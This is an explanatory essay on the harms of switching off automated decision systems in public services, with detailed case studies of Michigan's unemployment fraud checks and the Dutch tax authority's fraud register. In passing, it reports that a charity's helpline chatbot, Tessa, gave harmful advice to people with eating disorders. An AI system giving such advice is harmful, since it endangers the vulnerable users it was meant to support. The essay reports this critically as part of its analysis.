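# The risks of abruptly withdrawing automated systems from critical services

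## What it means to withdraw a system that a service depends on

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, decisions about people. Some follow fixed rules that a programmer wrote, while others use machine learning to derive their rules from past cases. Public bodies use these systems in policing, schools and immigration, and heavily in welfare. *The Automated Welfare State*, a chapter on the rights of marginalised people, describes automated decision-making as the most common form of AI in the administration of social services.

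Some of these systems turn out to break the law or hurt the people whose cases they handle, and then somebody has to turn them off. Campaigners and courts have mostly argued about whether to do so. Far fewer people have studied the weeks that follow, when claims keep arriving and the software that handled them is gone. Turning a system off can also do harm, and how much depends on what the system was doing and what is ready to replace it.

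### Eligibility, fraud detection and triage

An eligibility system works out whether someone qualifies for a benefit. In 2006 the US state of Indiana signed a ten-year contract with IBM and a call-centre company to automate applications for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other benefits that more than a million residents received. The governor cancelled the contract in 2009 after complaints about long waits, lost documents and improper rejections (Redden, Brand and colleagues, *Automating Public Services*, 2022).

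North Tyneside council, in north-east England, used fraud-detection software that rated each housing benefit claim by its risk of being false. The rating determined how closely staff checked the claim.

Triage software puts cases in order. Britain's Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applications into green, amber and red. Two campaign groups took the Home Office to court, arguing that the sorting discriminated by nationality, and it dropped the tool in August 2020 before the court could review it. Even when triage software refuses no one, it affects who waits. Waiting is an inconvenience in a visa office, but it can be much more serious on a medical advice line.

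All such systems wrongly flag some legitimate cases (false positives) and miss some bad ones (false negatives). North Tyneside stopped using its software in 2019 because of false positives. The software often rated low-risk claims as high-risk without giving a reason, which delayed payment to an unknown number of people. Designers can usually reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. Police in Durham used a tool called HART to help decide which arrested people could enter a rehabilitation programme instead of being prosecuted, and its designers accepted overestimates of high risk to avoid rating dangerous people as safe.

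When fraud is rare, false positives are a bigger problem than a newcomer would guess. Suppose that 10,000 claims arrive, 100 of them fraudulent, and that a filter catches 90 of the frauds while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest claims. It flags 585 people, of whom 495 have done nothing wrong. These figures are invented, but the pattern occurs in practice. Los Angeles County dropped a pilot tool for predicting harm to children that had a reported false positive rate of 95%, which an official feared would overwhelm the service. In the fraud example, turning off the filter and paying every claim would eliminate the 495 false positives but increase the number of missed frauds from 10 to 100. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what happens to people after they are flagged and how much a missed fraud costs, which these figures don't include.

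### Kinds of withdrawal

Withdrawal means any deliberate end to a system's use, whether temporary or permanent, whole or partial. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) defines "abandonment" more broadly, to include systems that an organisation decides never to build. Withdrawal excludes these because dropping a system that nobody has used yet leaves no gap in a service.

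A suspension, or pause, is a withdrawal that the operator means to be temporary, but that intention is a poor guide to whether the system will return. In April 2018, Immigration New Zealand paused work on a tool for predicting which migrants would overstay or cause trouble, and by July it was scrapping the work. Abandoned systems can also return. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched an incident database for systems that organisations had given up, and had to discard many candidates because the operator had later brought the system back, sometimes in another place or with one feature removed.

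Cancelling a system is meant to end its use permanently. Denmark, for example, introduced a digital tax collection system called EFI across the country in 2013 and shut it down in 2015, after an official review judged it so flawed and complex that it would be extremely difficult to repair.

An operator can instead return to an earlier version or method, if one still exists. In 2020 British exam boards threw out the grades that an algorithm had assigned to school-leavers and used the teachers' assessments. These were already available because they were among the things the algorithm had adjusted. An operator can also replace the system with a different product. The courts of Spokane, in Washington state, spent nearly three years testing and adjusting a risk assessment tool for deciding whom to hold before trial, then replaced it with a simpler off-the-shelf tool that needed less data.

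A withdrawal can also be partial, with the software still running but no longer allowed to act alone. For example, Michigan's unemployment agency agreed in a 2017 settlement to stop using its system's automated functions without human review, according to *Robogovt* (Cambridge University Press, 2025).

An accidental outage is not a withdrawal, because nobody decides on it. To a claimant, the first day may feel the same, since the page does not load and the payment does not arrive. But engineers can end an outage by restoring the same system, whereas an agency may not restore a system that a court has found unlawful, however badly the alternative performs. A plan for outages therefore covers only part of the problem, because it relies on the old system coming back.

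### What makes a system embedded

Here, "embedded system" means a system that staff, other software and legal procedures have come to rely on, rather than, as in engineering, a computer inside a device. The fallback is whatever does the work once the system is off, which may be staff, an older version, another supplier or a simple rule. Fallback capacity is the number of cases a day that the fallback can handle at acceptable quality.

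Volume is the plainest source of dependence. Australia's welfare agency once had people check each case in which its data suggested an overpayment, and it sent about 20,000 debt notices a year. After it automated the process in 2016, in the scheme that critics named Robodebt, the number at one point reached 20,000 a week. At the old pace, staff would have needed a year to get through one such week. (Nobody needed those notices to go out, as it happens, and many were wrong. With benefit applications the same ratio would have been a disaster.)

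An organisation that automates to save money tends to do so by cutting jobs, which removes the people who could take over if the system were withdrawn. The US National Eating Disorders Association, a charity, dismissed its helpline staff shortly before activists showed that its chatbot, Tessa, was giving harmful advice. When the charity withdrew Tessa, the staff who could have taken over the conversations had already gone. An organisation can also lack expertise because its supplier holds it. In the case of Denmark's EFI, the supplier, Accenture, rather than the tax authority, knew how the system worked.

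Other software and other organisations can also depend on an automated system. A score or a flag usually triggers something else, such as a letter, a payment block or a referral. Some Australians first learned that Robodebt had flagged them when a debt collector rang. Anyone who stops a system needs to know what relies on its output, because another program may treat a missing score as an error, a zero or a pass.

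The last kind of dependence is legal, and agencies may notice it late. English councils that used risk ratings for housing benefit claims did so under a formal government policy that set a level of checking for each risk group. Without the ratings, officials cannot apply that policy and need a new rule to know what evidence to ask for. The Netherlands went further and in 2014 passed a law for SyRI, a system that combined government records to find likely welfare and tax fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague found that the legislation itself violated the right to private life, so changes to the software could not have made the system lawful.

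### When "off" is a safe state

In safety engineering, the safe state is the condition a service or machine should enter when its system stops, chosen so that stopping does the least harm. For a power saw, that condition is off, but an aircraft's flight controls must keep working through a fault while it is in the air. Designers therefore duplicate the critical parts. *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) explains that they place these parts in different areas of the aircraft so that one fire or impact cannot disable them all.

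Engineers call the saw fail-safe and the flight controls fail-operational. A system that keeps working after a fault, but with reduced performance, is fail-degraded. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) compared definitions from car engineering, computing, nuclear safety and spaceflight and found that they overlapped and sometimes contradicted one another. They also cite the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz's observation that a safe state is a condition of the thing under control, not of the computer that controls it. This matters a great deal for public services, where the question is whether the claimant's income or the patient in the queue is safe, not whether the software is safely off.

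*Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022) uses "fail-silent" for a function that simply shuts down and reserves "fail-safe" for one that also switches to a safe state. An agency that turns off a program without arranging anything else has built a fail-silent service. Whether that service is also safe depends on luck or on what the program did.

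Switching off an automated system that penalises benefit claimants is close to safe, because people keep getting paid. Sweden ran a system that checked whether people on a certain unemployment benefit were meeting their obligations, and sent warnings or withheld money if they were not. A review in 2018 found that 10–15% of its decisions were wrong, and the government switched it off. Switching off Australia's automated penalties for jobseekers would also leave people paid. Some claimants who broke the rules will avoid a sanction, but that is a small harm compared with wrongly stopping the money someone lives on.

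When an agency withdraws an automated fraud check, it can let every claim through, in which case more fraudulent claims will be paid. Or it can hold every claim until a person has reviewed it, which treats all claimants as suspects until the backlog clears. The agency has to choose between these or find a cruder check as a compromise, and a good choice is much easier to make before the day of the shutdown. Eligibility software is harder still to withdraw, because without the system or a fallback nobody gets a decision, and for a new applicant with no savings that amounts to a refusal. Without a triage system, cases are handled in order of arrival.

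The comparison with machines has limits. Everyone on board an aircraft agrees that it should stay up, whereas a finance ministry and a benefit claimant may disagree about which resting condition is safe for a welfare office. Stolte and colleagues also cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's rule that a component is fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and a stated situation. In public services, the situation includes how long the stoppage lasts. Under the faulty EFI, Danish tax claims worth billions of crowns expired or went uncollected. Turning a collection system off for a month may do no damage, but leaving it off for years lets more claims expire or go uncollected.

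### The Data Justice Lab survey

The broadest evidence on withdrawn public systems is the survey by Redden and colleagues, of the research group Data Justice Lab. They found 61 automated systems that government agencies had paused or cancelled in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. To find them, they asked researchers and civil society organisations in those places for examples between February and September 2020, and searched news reports, government documents and institutional websites by keyword. They then studied twelve cases in depth, four each in fraud detection, child welfare and policing, and interviewed 23 people.

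For each case they noted every factor that seemed to have contributed to the decision, so the counts add up to far more than 61.

| Factor in the decision to pause or cancel | Cases |
|---|---|
| Agency's own doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Civil society criticism or protest | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
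| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the product | 3 |

The most common factor in stopping the surveyed systems was that officials concluded they did not work, although the survey's press release, Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022), emphasized community opposition, lawsuits and investigative reporting. Outside pressure mattered more once a system was in use. Of the 31 systems that agencies stopped after implementation, 17 had drawn investigative or critical media coverage, and 18 ended because of government review or legal challenge.

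Only those 31 cases bear on withdrawal. Of the other 30, eighteen were bans or moratoriums that the researchers classed as pre-emptive, mostly on facial recognition; nine ended after a pilot; and three never left development. Just over half of the 61 came from policing and law, twelve from welfare and benefits, and one from health. The survey therefore offers perhaps a dozen examples from the services where a sudden stop would hurt people most.

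The study by Redden and colleagues also cannot show how often withdrawal happens. Few governments keep registers of their automated systems, so the 61 cases cannot be compared with a total. A search that relies on experts' tips and press coverage will also find scandals but miss systems that were retired quietly. Redden and colleagues chose countries partly by the languages they could read. They acknowledge that desk research seldom establishes why an agency acted, least of all whether a newspaper story was decisive.

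The study of 61 cancelled government systems did not set out to record the effects of switching them off. Each short entry has a heading for why the agency dropped the system but none for what happened next. A few details appear anyway: Houston's school district did not replace its teacher-scoring software, and Michigan's unemployment agency went back to assessment by people. The twelve longer studies close with a note on the future, but the one on SyRI, for instance, covers plans to revise Dutch fraud detection and the minister's interest in a new instrument. It gives no figures for fraud that went unchecked in the meantime or for the work that fell to staff. This is not a failing in a study of why governments cancel systems, but it means the 61 cases cannot be cited as proof that withdrawal is either harmless or dangerous.

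Later counts of abandoned systems still do not show how services coped without them. Johnson and colleagues examined 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of them successful, and followed what became of past decisions and compensation, but not how the service coped. Chappidi and Singh found 91 abandoned systems among 2,109 database entries, 77 of them abandoned after deployment, and listed the broader impacts of removing AI systems as a subject for future research. Both teams drew on the same public incident database, which leans towards cases that made the news, so their shared finding that most known abandonments come after deployment is weaker evidence than it would be from two independent samples.

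## Losing the protection a system gave: unemployment fraud checks in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency provides some of the evidence missing from these counts. It turned off most of its fraud checks in April 2020, and consultants and state auditors later reconstructed what happened. Those checks were part of Fraud Manager, which screened claims before the agency paid them. Five years earlier, the agency had stopped using a different system, MiDAS, which issued findings of fraud against people who had already received benefits. News reports often call both systems MiDAS.

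### Automatic fraud findings, 2013 to 2015

The agency began running its claims on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $52 million, in October 2013. The state's main aim when it invited bids in 2010 was to cut operating costs, according to Bridge Michigan, and in the year the software went live the governor signed a budget that removed more than 500 agency jobs. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with other records, such as employers' wage reports. Where the two conflicted, it could issue a finding of fraud, with penalties, without any staff member reviewing it. Employers reported wages by the quarter and people claimed by the week, so someone who earned money in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have committed fraud. One woman who had drawn $2,500 over three months received a demand for nearly $100,000.

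The state eventually reviewed every fraud case from October 2013 to August 2015, involving 49,910 people. The results appear in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Among the cases that nobody had appealed, software alone had decided 40,195, and reviewers reversed 85% of those findings. In another 22,589 cases, the software had started the process and an investigator then took part. Reviewers still reversed 44% of these. The 93% figure that still circulates comes from an earlier, partial review, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.

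Most of the people whose fraud findings the state reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not meant to defraud anyone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives an interim count in which only 5% of reversals were for lack of any overpayment. MiDAS was therefore much worse at telling fraud from error than at finding overpayments, and the agency could drop the automatic fraud findings while keeping the data matching.

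Michigan's unemployment agency stopped using MiDAS to make fraud findings automatically in August 2015, on the 7th according to Government Technology. IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* dates the decision to September, after federal pressure and a lawsuit. From then on, staff investigated each case, contacted the claimant or employer if they needed more information, and made the finding themselves. The number of cases fell sharply. The agency had produced about 3,000 fraud cases a month under MiDAS, but in all of 2018 it opened 4,506 investigations into claimants who might have been working or earning. The comparison is rough because MiDAS had also been processing old cases dating back to 2007. But most of the cases that disappeared were false accusations, so it is hard to see the withdrawal as a loss of protection.

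Correcting the old fraud findings took much longer than stopping new ones. The state refunded $20.8 million after its 2017 review. A class action, *Bauserman*, led to a settlement of another $20 million, which the court finally approved on 29 January 2024, as the Michigan Attorney General announced in *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Few of the accused could share in the settlement, because the state's supreme court had limited the case to people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015. According to MIRS News' *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, 8,205 people were eligible and 3,206 filed claims, compared with an initial estimate of more than 40,000 people affected. Judges cleared the woman with the $100,000 demand in 2018 and 2019, but when she lost another job in 2020, the agency began taking nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks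 towards the same disputed debt.

### How Fraud Manager worked before the pandemic

Fraud Manager checked each new claim against six main criteria, including odd addresses and suspicious bank routing numbers (the codes that identify a bank). If a claim matched one, the software opened an "issue", which blocked payment but was not a finding of guilt. Payment stayed blocked until someone resolved the issue, often by asking the claimant for proof of identity.

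The check ran on the evening a claim arrived. That was soon enough, because the agency also held every new claim for ten business days so that the former employer could dispute it. About two weeks after filing, claimants certified that they were still out of work, and the agency paid them if no issue was open. Turning the check off was unsafe because claims then went through to payment unscreened.

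### Spring 2020, control by control

Before the pandemic the agency received about 5,000 claims a week. In spring 2020 weekly claims peaked at over 388,000, five times the record from the 2008–09 recession. Lawmakers of both parties wanted the money paid quickly. Congress also created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, a programme for self-employed people and others outside ordinary insurance, and required states to let applicants certify their own eligibility. The Michigan Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity (2020) later published a chronology, written by the consultants Deloitte, of what the agency did next.

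The agency began by dropping the ten-day employer hold, a change that took full effect on 31 March. Many businesses had closed their offices and could not answer letters, so staff saw the hold as a delay with little benefit. On 30 March the agency also reassigned its 76-person investigations unit, many of them to the call centre. Fraud Manager could still raise issues, but few people remained to investigate them.

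Once the hold was gone, first payments could go out before they were screened, though nobody had decided to stop screening them. Fraud Manager still ran every evening, but claims were being backdated so that weeks of benefit fell due at once, and a person could file, certify and get paid within a day, hours before the software checked the claim. Deloitte's chronology describes the gap as an unintended by-product of dropping the hold and extending backdating, and dates it from 31 March. The department's covering letter attributes it to a developer's sequencing error and dates it from 5 April. Staff seem not to have realised until the middle of May that the evening check had depended on the hold.

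Backdating made each mistake expensive. Before the pandemic, the largest possible first payment was $1,448. By mid-May, a first payment could exceed $9,000, including a federal supplement of $600 a week. By late July, the maximum had passed $19,000, though by then a manager had to review payments that large.

Managers then deliberately turned off fraud filters because they were concerned that some criteria flagged too many legitimate claims. By 13 April they had deactivated every Fraud Manager criterion except the one for suspicious bank routing numbers, which they considered the most important. They also turned off a check against the state's driving licence records. That check had held up claims from people who had a licence from another state, mistyped a number or changed their name on marriage. When the agency released those claims, a coding error also released claims held for other reasons,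 including mismatched Social Security records. From 11 April staff could accept proof of identity over the phone.

Some managers objected. On 3 April the head of internal controls emailed colleagues that the director had said fraud prevention was not a high priority. The director later denied saying this. The managers decided not to take their concerns to the department above them. Three days later the state's technology department drafted a document on the risks of changing so much so fast, but the agency's executives never signed it. Nine of the 18 requests for system changes in Deloitte's chronology lacked the required approval form, and the people Deloitte interviewed disagreed about who had the final say.

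On 11 May a woman told the agency that someone had filed a claim in her name. On 14 May the US Secret Service warned states about a Nigerian fraud ring, and on 18 May staff found six claims that had all been paid into one bank account. On 19 May the agency stopped all outgoing payments and moved the screening to before payment. It took longer to restore the other controls.

| Control | Weakened or removed | Returned |
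|---|---|---|
| Fraud Manager screening before first payment | 31 March or 5 April | 19 May |
| Investigations unit | 30 March | 22 May, with about 20 people; full strength in January 2021 |
| Fraud Manager filters, all but one | 13 April | 22 May to 29 June |
| Limits on backdated claims | 16 March to 9 April | 11 June, as a manager's review of large backdated payments |
| Documents as proof of identity | 11 April | 28 July |
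| Ten-day employer hold | 31 March | 24 September |
| Driving licence comparison | 24 April | Still off on 23 October |

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA releases report on potential fraud exposure* (2020) gives 22 May as the date all the filters returned, but Deloitte describes a series of changes that lasted until 29 June. Deloitte also found that some of the restored filters, including one for out-of-state addresses, had coding mistakes and did not work as intended.

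The extra staff who helped to keep payments moving also created a risk of fraud. The agency took on about 1,800 contractors and left background checks to the firms that supplied them. Federal prosecutors charged one contractor with releasing more than $2 million on fraudulent claims. The agency dismissed her on 17 June, but nobody cancelled her access, and she kept using the system.

### The estimates of what got through

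In 2020 the agency expected to have lost "hundreds of millions" of dollars to impostors. A second Deloitte report, in December 2021, estimated that potentially fraudulent payments between 1 March 2020 and 30 September 2021 came to $8.4 to $8.51 billion, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan paid up to $8.5 billion in fraudulent jobless claims*. The State of Michigan's *Gov. Whitmer solidifies anti fraud measures to protect unemployed workers* (2021) divides this into $2.7–2.8 billion paid to likely impostors and $5.6–5.7 billion paid to real people who had probably misrepresented their eligibility.

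Deloitte also estimated that the agency had prevented $43.7 billion in fraud over the same months, but this figure deserves less trust. The state paid out $34.5 billion in benefits in that period, according to WGVU News (2021), so paying the blocked claims would have more than doubled the total. Any such estimate depends on how much one assumes each blocked claim would have drawn. Deloitte's staff had also worked alongside the agency's investigators since July 2020, so the firm was partly estimating the success of an effort it had joined.

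The state's Auditor General examined the same events to see whether the agency could justify its payments. In *Claims Processing During the COVID-19 Pandemic, Unemployment Insurance Agency* (Michigan Office of the Auditor General, 2023), auditors questioned $10.2 billion of payments and reported eleven failings of the most serious grade. They said that reassigning investigators and removing fraud controls had "greatly reduced" the agency's ability to protect the programme (quoted in WXYZ's *‘Not effective’: Audit criticizes Michigan Unemployment Agency operations during pandemic*). They also obtained emails in which the director at the time urged staff "not to find fraud against claimants" (The Washington Times, 2023).

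Most of the $10.2 billion, however, had little to do with filters. The reporter Scott McClallen explains that the agency had put invalid eligibility criteria on the application form and had not required some claimants to certify that they met the federal criteria. It paid $8.3 billion for benefit weeks between February and June 2020 without that certification. The auditors' figure measures payments the agency could not support, many of which may have gone to people who would have qualified if the agency had asked them the right question. It overlaps with Deloitte's estimate, so the two can't be added together. A final audit, in December 2023, found more than $245 million paid on ineligible claims, including some from people in prison, according to Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023).

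The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed or partly agreed with all the findings of the January 2023 audit, but resented the audit itself. In the agency's *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023), Julia Dale, its director since October 2021, called the audit a "rehashing" of problems that her staff had since fixed, and pointed out that leaders of both parties had pressed the agency to rush money to people during the pandemic. Both points are fair, but in making them she did not dispute what happened in April.

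The auditors also found that the agency had formally identified intentional misrepresentation in only 28 claims under the new federal programme, worth $342,000, compared with Deloitte's estimate in the billions. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023) gives as a reason that MiDAS had no programming that would let staff make such findings on questions specific to the new programme. The same software had earlier produced thousands of fraud findings without staff involvement.

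### How much did the missing filters cause?

The $8.4 billion estimate does not measure the effect of the April decision, partly because it covers nineteen months, while most of the filters were off for between six and eleven weeks.

Nearly all the fraud Deloitte estimated must date from the seven months between March and October 2020, which is still much longer than the filters were off. FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan paid at least $8.5B in fraudulent job claims during pandemic* (2021) gives the estimates as shares of benefits paid. Likely impostors took 9.7% of the money in those months and 0.46% in the year after, while misrepresentation fell from 20.1% to 0.11%. Even if the state had paid the entire $34.5 billion in that later year, the combined 0.57% would be less than $200 million. The agency went further in its 2023 reply and said that over 99.54% of impostor fraud fell in the first 90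 days. That number looks like a slip, because it is 100 minus 0.46, and the 0.46% is the share of later benefits that went to likely impostors, not the share of impostor fraud that happened later.

A more serious difficulty is that about two-thirds of the estimated fraud involved real people misstating their circumstances. Filters for strange addresses and bank codes are designed to catch impostors, and a claimant who uses her own name, address and bank account but exaggerates her lost earnings will pass most of them. The employer hold could have caught some of these claims, but over 97% of the estimated fraud was in federal programmes, which covered many self-employed people with no employer to ask.

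The federal rules would have drawn criminals to Michigan whatever its agency did. Self-certified eligibility, a $600 weekly supplement and compulsory backdating applied in every state. Federal investigators estimated likely unemployment fraud nationwide at more than $76 billion. By the time Michigan's fraud rate fell, the supplement had expired and the agency had hired more investigators and added new filters, so the old filters alone cannot explain the fall either.

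There is better evidence on a smaller scale. On 27 May 2020 the agency estimated that it might have paid $1.5 billion on higher-risk claims before Fraud Manager had screened them. The software might have flagged these claims, but some would have been honest. In June, when the agency looked for flags that it could safely clear in bulk, it chose types with an estimated fraud rate of 7–8%. If the same rate held for the $1.5 billion, a little over $100 million went to impostors. The true share was probably higher, by an unknown amount, because the agency had picked those types for their low risk.

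The agency also agreed that Fraud Manager or another tool would have flagged a handful of fraudulent claims examined by auditors before the first payment, if the sequencing had been right. The next spring, a new wave of suspect claims hit the same federal programme. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA Stops New Wave of Imposter Claims for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* (2021), staff held about 100,000 flagged claims and paid none of them. By then the agency had added protections that did not exist in March 2020, so this is evidence for screening in general, not for the particular filters it had turned off.

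This evidence suggests that the loss of screening cost between a hundred million and a couple of billion dollars, mostly in payments to impostors, and that most of the $8.4 billion had other causes. No one can say how much of the loss came from the filters, the sequencing error, the hold or the missing investigators, because they all failed within the same few weeks and each made the others worse. For example, a filter can't stop a fraudulent payment if it flags the claim after the money has gone out and the investigator who should review it is answering phones.

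### The harm of leaving the filters on

The managers who turned off the filters faced a real problem, because each flag blocked someone's income until a person resolved it, and claims arrived much faster than the agency could resolve flags. In April 2020 the agency made 90% of first payments within three weeks of finding a claimant eligible, slightly better than its average over the previous five years. But Bridge Michigan reports that when a claim raised a question about eligibility, the agency settled only 20% within three weeks, compared with 74% before. More filters would have moved people from the group that was paid on time to the group that waited.

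When the agency brought its checks back, it became clear what this would have been like. In May it stopped payment on 640,000 claims, including 340,000 from people it had already been paying, because it had trouble verifying identities. Clearing all 640,000 would have taken at least a year at the normal pace of manual review. Bridge Michigan, counting slightly differently, found that the system had flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million claims, almost a third. One claimant, a server in Detroit, tried more than 30 times to upload her identity documents and had to ask her landlord for more time to pay the rent. By 6 July the agency had resolved 445,000 of the flags, but it would not say how many had turned out to be fraud.

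If the agency holds 1,000 claims of that type for a week, each worth the spring 2020 maximum of $962, the 7–8% estimate implies that it keeps about $72,000 from impostors and delays about $890,000 to everyone else. Honest claimants eventually get their money, while money paid to a criminal abroad is mostly lost, so a hold of a few days is easy to defend, but a three-month hold on a family without savings is not. In June the agency responded by clearing these flags all at once, and it later found that some of the released claims were fraudulent.

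Dropping a noisy filter was therefore defensible, and the driving licence comparison looks like a good one to have dropped. It is much harder to defend sending a first payment of as much as $9,000, as the agency could in mid-May, to someone whose claim Fraud Manager had not yet screened. The agency could have paid the current week at once and held the backdated sum for review, which would have given claimants money for rent and made a stolen identity worth far less. It introduced a version of this on 11 June, when managers began to review payments covering more than four weeks.

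In December 2021 the governor ordered the agency to use Fraud Manager, or a similar system, consistently and not to suspend it without the approval of the department's director. The order settled who decides on a suspension, which the agency's managers could not agree on in April 2020.

### Stopping the service instead of the check

Two other states responded to the same pressures by interrupting the service. Washington held back unemployment payments for two days in May 2020 while it investigated a surge of impostor claims. California stopped taking new claims for two weeks in September 2020 to introduce a new identity check and work on its backlog.

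Washington delayed payments it already owed to claimants, but only by two days. California's halt was harder on people because those who had just lost a job could not file a claim until it ended. It also came late, six months into the pandemic. California has confirmed at least $20 billion in fraudulent payments, but that total does not separate losses before the halt from losses after it. Both states accepted a delay of known length so that they could examine the claims.

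A much shorter pause could have given Michigan a good deal of protection. When state staff realized in May that payments were going out before the evening screening, they stopped the payments, and correcting the sequence took less than a day.

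## Stopping without a lawful replacement: fraud reports at the Dutch tax authority

In February 2020 the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, switched off its register of suspected fraud because the register broke privacy law. Michigan's agency could correct its payment sequence within a day because no law stopped it from running the same software again, but the Belastingdienst could not lawfully restart its register. Reports of possible fraud kept arriving from prosecutors, inspectors, companies and members of the public. The authority took nearly four years to resume work on just two of the roughly forty types of report it wanted to handle again.

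### What the register held

The Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV, roughly "fraud reporting facility") began as paper notes and then spreadsheets in local tax offices. In 2009 the authority gave staff elsewhere access to one office's version, mainly because it already existed, and later rebuilt it as FSV. The Dutch finance ministry dated the rebuilding to 2014 in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, 2020). But staff recorded reports in FSV from 2013, according to *De fraudeaanpak en privacy puzzel*, a 2025 study by the tax authority's oversight body, the Inspectie belastingen, toeslagen en douane.

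Those reports ranged from unproven tips to established fraud, and FSV had no clear way to mark the difference. Staff consulted it when they assessed tax returns and applications for benefits that the authority paid, and when they exchanged information with other public bodies. Officially, a listing alone could not settle a case, but it could move a return or application from automatic processing to manual review. FSV was therefore a borderline case of an automated decision system, because it helped determine who was checked more closely, but a person then made the decision.

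Information from the register also spread outside it. Staff could export records to a spreadsheet, edit them and load them back. The Ministerie van Financiën (2023) later reported 47 internal emails containing lists that showed who was in FSV. Fraud reports could also affect people whom nobody had reported. The Dutch privacy regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, recalled in *Advies omgaan met signalen en meldingen over vermoedens van niet-naleving* (2026) that the benefits office had used characteristics from a single report to select a large group of similar people for checks.

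Consultants who studied FSV also recommended a closer look at RAM, a risk model that combined data from 72 sources. The authority had "frozen" RAM in May 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, but could still access part of the model's database until January 2021.

The regulator investigated FSV in 2020 and 2021 and called it a blacklist that wrongly marked people as potential fraudsters. It put the number of people listed at about 250,000, while the Belastingdienst's *Plan van aanpak SP Stop FSV*, a plan for completing the work of informing and compensating them, gives 270,000. The regulator found that the authority had no proper legal basis for the register and had not defined its purpose clearly enough. The authority also let too many staff read the records, kept the records too long, and did not correct them after an investigation had cleared someone.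 People on the list could face serious consequences, such as being wrongly refused a personal payment plan for tax debts. In April 2022 the regulator fined the authority €3.7 million.

### Thirteen months of warning

The GDPR requires an impact assessment before an organisation handles personal data in a way that poses a high risk to people. The authority commissioned one for FSV in August 2018 and had a draft by January 2019. The draft covered only the software, not what staff did with the information. Ministers later admitted that its conclusions should have gone straight to the authority's privacy officer and the ministry's data protection officer, but neither saw the draft until 20 February 2020. In the meantime, the authority cut the number of user authorisations from over 5,000 to about 1,300 and tightened the rules for getting one, but did not carry out all the other measures in the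 draft.

Journalists sent questions about FSV on 10 February 2020, and the responsible ministers first heard about it eight days later. The authority turned FSV off on the evening of 27 February, on the data protection officer's advice. It could have used the thirteen months after the draft to prepare a lawful replacement, but it had only seventeen days between the first press questions and the shutdown.

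Two months after the switch-off, the ministers could not tell parliament exactly how the offices had used FSV or whether it had harmed anyone. A fallback was also hard to design, because nobody had a full description of the work it would have to take over.

Under a temporary arrangement, staff directly involved in a case could still act on a report that called for immediate investigation. The authority also continued to share reports with prosecutors, municipalities and others where a law or an agreement required it. Staff wrote every report on a form and put it in a "data vault", where they could add new information but nobody could read what was stored. The ministers expected staff to work through the vault once there was an approved procedure, and they wanted that procedure quickly because fraud reports lose value over time.

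That expectation was too hopeful. By 2023 the ministry was describing a stock of halted reports held in email inboxes. The authority examined a sample early that year and found that the reports had no common structure and were often too vague or poorly supported. Staff could not pick out the relevant ones by any simple set of features. A vault could preserve the reports, but someone still had to read them one by one, and they were by then three years older.

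The ministry has consistently written that the authority suspended the handling of "a part" of the fraud reports, while the regulator says their use almost stopped. Some channels stayed open, including regional partnerships against organised crime. Ordinary tax audits also continued, but auditors could not consult FSV or the vault.

### Three attempts at a replacement

The authority first designed the Tijdelijke Signalenvoorziening (TSV), a temporary facility for recording and handling reports, and sent its impact assessment to the regulator. In July 2022 the regulator advised against using it. According to the inspectorate, TSV did not meet the legal requirements either. The regulator specifically objected that the assessment covered only how reports came in, not what staff would do with them or what might then happen to the people concerned. The risk of discrimination lies mostly in that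 second stage, when officials choose whom to investigate. The draft assessment of FSV three years earlier had the same gap. The authority followed the advice and never put TSV into use.

In February 2023 the tax authority started again with a programme for tax reports and information flows, known by its Dutch initials PFMI. The new team first asked every part of the organisation which flows of reports had stopped and which were still running. It then ranked the flows from other public bodies by how reliable, concrete and traceable the reports were and how much tax was probably at stake. The team worked out the safeguards for two flows and planned to use them as a blueprint for the rest, instead of creating one large system for everything.

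The directorate responsible for small and medium-sized businesses did not want to wait for this. Bodies such as the public prosecutor and the Labour Inspectorate sent it what it called urgent reports about suspected large-scale tax abuse connected with organised crime or labour fraud, including exploitation and human trafficking. The directorate set up its own fast track alongside PFMI and worked on it for about a year, but decided in May 2024 not to use the result. The Ministerie van Financiën (2025) attributes this decision to negative advice in the final phase from the ministry's data protection officer or that officer's deputy.

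The organisations that sent the urgent reports could still use their own powers to pursue traffickers and exploitative employers, but they lost the tax authority's contribution. That contribution can matter a great deal in such cases, because unpaid payroll tax or unexplained income may be easier to prove than coercion.

In March 2025 the state secretary responsible for the tax authority told parliament that the new process was ready. The authority had restarted two types of report by then and five by the end of June.

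| Type of report | Restarted |
|---|---|
| Suspicious transactions, passed on by the tax authority's criminal investigators | December 2023 |
| Suspected misuse of companies, from the justice ministry | December 2023 |
| Reports from the Financial Expertise Centre, a partnership against financial crime | 1 June 2025 |
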